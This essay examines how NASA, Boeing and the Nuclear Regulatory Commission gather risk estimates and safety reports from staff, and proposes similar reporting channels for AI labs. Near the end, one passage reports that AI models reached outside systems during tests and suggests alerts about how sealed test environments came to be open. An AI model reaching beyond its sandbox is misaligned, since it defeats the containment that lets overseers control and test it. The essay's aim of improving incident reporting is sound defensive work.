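The commission learned that hot gas had leaked past a rubber seal in one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters, and that the manufacturer's engineers had advised against launching in the cold. Feynman wanted to know whether engineers and managers also disagreed about parts that hadn't failed. Feynman (1987) recalled in a lecture that he asked NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center for a couple of main-engine engineers and no managers. The next morning, managers came with the engineers and brought a 123-page presentation.

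Feynman asked three engineers and a middle manager called Lovingood to write down the probability that an engine failure would cause a flight to fail. The engineers each wrote about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it and described the studies and checks that determined reliability. Feynman told him he had "weaseled" and asked again. Lovingood said he was 100% confident, then "minus epsilon", meaning a tiny amount less, and finally put epsilon at 1 in 100,000.

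Writing the answers separately kept people from adjusting them to match the manager's or each other's. Feynman also asked about one kind of failure on one flight, and he didn't accept a description of a process in place of a number. But the engineers were not anonymous, because their manager was in the room and Feynman showed him their answers immediately. They may have felt safe because a presidential commission was asking and a shuttle had just exploded. The three engineers had also probably studied the same failures, so their estimates together are little more informative than one.

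In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. He also gave four estimates for the engines alone.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of mission failure due to the engines |
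|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Rocketdyne's engineers gave estimates closer to those of NASA's managers than to those of the engineers at Marshall, so rank can't fully explain the differences. Rocketdyne's engineers had built the engine and may have been too optimistic about it, as Google's project teams were about their own deadlines. Feynman found no such split over the shuttle's computer systems, where engineers and managers communicated well.

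Feynman theorized that NASA had oversold the shuttle to Congress and that its leaders preferred not to hear about problems, though he admitted that many people rejected this theory. If so, the managers' figure may have been something they wanted to believe rather than a lie. NASA argued in one document that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

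### Two losses in 135 flights

NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, or about one loss per 68 flights. The chance of at least two losses would have been about one in a million if the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, and 39% if it had been 1 in 100. The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was therefore almost certainly far too low. Two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any constant risk per flight from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, so the record doesn't show that 1 in 100 was exactly right.

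Feynman also collected his answers after Challenger had exploded, so the 110 flights that followed are a fairer test. One loss in those 110 flights is still more than 300 times as likely if the risk per flight was 1 in 100 as if it was 1 in 100,000.

But the shuttle's record doesn't show that the three engineers at Marshall were right, because they had estimated the risk from the main engines, which caused neither loss. A booster seal failed on Challenger, and foam from the fuel tank damaged Columbia's wing. If the engines had posed a risk of 1 in 200 per flight, NASA would have had a 51% chance of flying all 135 missions without losing a shuttle to them. At Lovingood's 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been almost 100%. The absence of engine losses is therefore about twice as likely under Lovingood's figure, but this is weak evidence for it, especially as NASA kept improving the engines.

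Data also supported the higher estimates for the whole shuttle. NASA's range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the risk a little below 1 in 100. Lab employees have no comparable record of past catastrophes. Outsiders also can't assume that junior staff will be more worried than senior staff, as they were at NASA, because Marks had the impression that senior people at AI companies are more concerned.

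Feynman's method could still be useful at a lab. If three engineers estimate a risk at 1 in 200 and their manager estimates it at 1 in 100,000, at least one side is badly wrong, even if nobody knows the true risk. A regulator could ask a lab's testers and executives the same precise question separately, then ask both groups to explain any large gap.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, but that airline had warned only its own pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

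The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), wanted crews to share such near misses. But it also punishes pilots who break its rules, and it recognised that this would make them less likely to trust a programme it ran, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. It therefore asked NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the system works.

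1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved in aviation describes an incident or hazard to NASA, online or on paper.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without identifying the reporter, to an organisation with the power to fix it.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details.
4. NASA removes all identifying information and returns the part of the form that shows the reporter's name and the date. The reporter keeps this strip as proof of having filed.
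5. NASA destroys the original and adds selected reports to a public database.

The system is therefore confidential at first, which makes the phone call possible. It becomes nearly anonymous once NASA has destroyed the original, because NASA then no longer has a name that a court could demand.

The reporter also gets limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the pilot must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude therefore has a personal incentive to report it promptly.

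NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million and issued more than 8,150 alerts. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. Many alerts lead to small repairs. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint, enlarge and move a marking that pilots might not see in bad weather. NASA says that the reports considerably influenced a 1981 rule against distracting pilots at critical moments, but that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report.

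### Why report counts aren't accident rates

ASRS excludes accidents and crimes, according to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, so a fatal crash would not add to the count. Reporting is also voluntary, so the number of reports can rise even as flying becomes safer. If incidents fell from 1,000 to 500 a month while the share that people report rose from 20% to 60%, the number of reports would rise from 200 to 300.

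The actual number of reports has changed for similar reasons. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but the danger of flying did not increase in proportion. Airlines now forward many of their own employees' reports, and NASA expected about 85% of its aviation reports to arrive that way in 2025, so a single large airline joining the scheme could raise the total. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic stopped much of the world's flying. Several people may also report the same event, and immunity gives pilots more reason to report their own violations than hazards that others caused.

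Counts of reports from different AI labs would be just as hard to compare.

### Boeing's survey on undue pressure

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to review every aircraft design, so it lets some Boeing employees approve work on its behalf. Boeing pays these employees, but in that role they are supposed to represent the FAA. Boeing surveyed them in November 2016, at the height of 737 MAX certification, and 39% of the more than 520 respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Of those, 80% had experienced it more than once. In comments, employees mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about their dual role. The committee's separate 2019 summary adds that 29% worried about "consequences" if they reported such pressure.

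The FAA certified the aircraft four months later. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The committee got the survey from a whistleblower. When committee members asked about the 39% at a hearing in October 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emphasised that 97% of respondents understood the process for reporting undue pressure. Boeing's chief engineer said the company trained managers on undue pressure and followed up on complaints, and that the FAA had audited the company's actions and agreed with them.

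The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, thought Muilenburg had ignored the question. They were right, because people who know how to report pressure can still have experienced it. But the survey doesn't prove that pressure caused the crashes, and respondents may have understood "undue" differently.

Boeing repeated the exercise in 2019. In 2022 it hired an outside firm, Integrity Lab, which worked with the FAA on the questions, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*.

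| Survey | Response rate | Experienced pressure or interference | Worried about retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, by Boeing | Over 520 people | 39% | 29% |
| 2019, by Boeing | 60% | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| 2022, by Integrity Lab | 71% | 13.9% | 24.1% |

The new questions and the outside collector make the 2019 result of 40.1% hard to compare with the 2022 result of 13.9%. The Spokesman-Review also gives a different figure for 2019, with 44% reporting undue pressure. Depending on what the people who didn't respond had experienced, the true share could have been anywhere from 24% to 64% in 2019 and from 10% to 39% in 2022. Conditions probably improved, but perhaps by less than the headline figures suggest.

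The FAA itself interviewed 32 Boeing employees in 2021, according to Stars and Stripes (2021), and planned an anonymous survey of all 1,400 people in the unit. Of those interviewed, 35% raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. The Daily Herald's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* quotes the agency's conclusion that Boeing's culture "appears to hamper" open communication with the FAA. Boeing referred the findings for internal review and reminded managers to respect the unit's independence.

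Some changes went further than reminders. By 2022 everyone in the unit had a named contact at the FAA, and Boeing had moved the people who did the most certification work under supervisors with regulatory experience. But the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* found in 2024, after more than 250 interviews, that retaliation was still possible through salary decisions and the rankings that determine furloughs. Employees also doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them. In a wider Boeing survey in May 2024, fewer than half of frontline manufacturing staff said their team didn't lower its standards under schedule pressure, according to Gulf News.

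### Formal dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear power, has a procedure for its own staff who have the same facts as their managers but think the managers have misjudged the danger. Neither ASRS nor Boeing's survey is designed for such disagreements. An NRC directive lets any employee or contractor file a "differing professional opinion" about an established technical, legal or policy position related to the agency's mission.

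The NRC (2014) expects people to raise concerns with their supervisor first. If that fails, they can use the procedure to take their view to the highest levels of management. A panel examines the objection, and the objector can propose names for one of its seats. A senior manager then decides in writing, and the objector can appeal. A related procedure, non-concurrence, lets staff object to a document before the agency approves it.

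This procedure is the closest of these precedents to a channel for risk judgments, and employees have long been afraid to use it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General noted that reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 had all found that staff feared reprisals. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15% of the workforce would be willing to raise a safety concern this way. The group's *Chillin' at the NRC* describes another survey, in which nearly a fifth of staff expected the procedure to have negative repercussions for those who used it. The group is a longstanding critic of the agency, but the figures come from surveys of NRC employees.

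People who had filed formal objections described worse experiences. In one survey, three-quarters of respondents reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities and 25% thought they had missed a promotion because they had objected, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. People with a grievance were probably more likely to respond, and the survey had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have had poor reviews anyway. But the inspector general substantiated several of the claims, and the agency acknowledged that even a mistaken belief in reprisals can keep people quiet.

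In January 2018 the procedure's former manager, Renee Pedersen, completed a 100-page study of reprisals at the NRC. In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) took the study as confirmation of the problem. The NRC replied that it was "not a consensus product" and did not represent the agency's final analysis.

Formal dissent also takes up staff time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) proposed scaling the agency's response to the safety significance of each objection. That is sensible if a neutral person judges the significance. At an AI lab, a manager could dismiss a colleague's 20% risk estimate as insignificant because the manager's own estimate was 1%.

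### What AI labs could copy

Pilots report safety problems to NASA partly because it neither employs nor punishes them. The FAA was not a suitable recipient because it can penalize pilots. Lab staff mainly fear their employer, so a regulator could be a suitable recipient for their reports. Getting anyone to act on the reports is harder. NASA can't order repairs, but it sends alerts to airports and to the FAA, which can. No US agency has comparable power over frontier models, and an outside assessor such as METR depends on the labs for access.

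The FAA can promise pilots immunity because it imposes the penalties it is waiving. A government agency that waived its own penalties would do little for an AI engineer who fears losing a job and $840,000 in unvested equity. A better model is NASA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System for railway workers. Railway companies sign agreements with their regulator that protect reporters from punishment by their employer as well as by the regulator. NASA expected about 4,000 such reports in 2025. An AI lab could sign a similar agreement covering both incident reports and risk estimates, and it couldn't change that agreement alone, as it could an internal policy.

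Boeing's question about undue pressure may be the easiest thing to copy, because respondents don't need a record of past disasters or any skill with probabilities. A lab could ask, "In the past 12 months, has anyone pressed you to change a safety finding or lower a risk estimate?" If 39% of the example lab's 400 safety-relevant staff (156 people) said yes, a regulator would have good reason to distrust the lab's other reassurances. An outside body should collect the answers and send the totals to the regulator and the managers on the same day. Boeing's 2016 results took almost three years to become public.

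People are also more likely to report if they can see that it makes a difference. NASA's monthly newsletter, which retells reported incidents and their lessons, typically gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. Boeing's safety chief admitted that the company had not done enough to tell employees what happened after they raised concerns. Labs would worry about revealing secrets by sharing warnings, but many useful warnings contain none. For example, models from Anthropic and OpenAI have reached outside systems during tests. An alert about how a supposedly sealed test environment came to be open would help other labs without describing how anyone trains a model. It would be harder to hide who reported the problem than in aviation, where thousands of airline pilots file reports every month.

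A bare risk estimate doesn't fit into such an alert, because nobody can work out from "I put it at 20%" what to repair. The NRC's procedure suits an estimate better, because it requires managers to answer an argument in writing. To reduce the fear that has kept NRC staff from using the procedure, an outside body could receive the objection, remove the employee's name and require the lab's board to answer in writing. The employee would still have to give reasons, which could reveal their identity.
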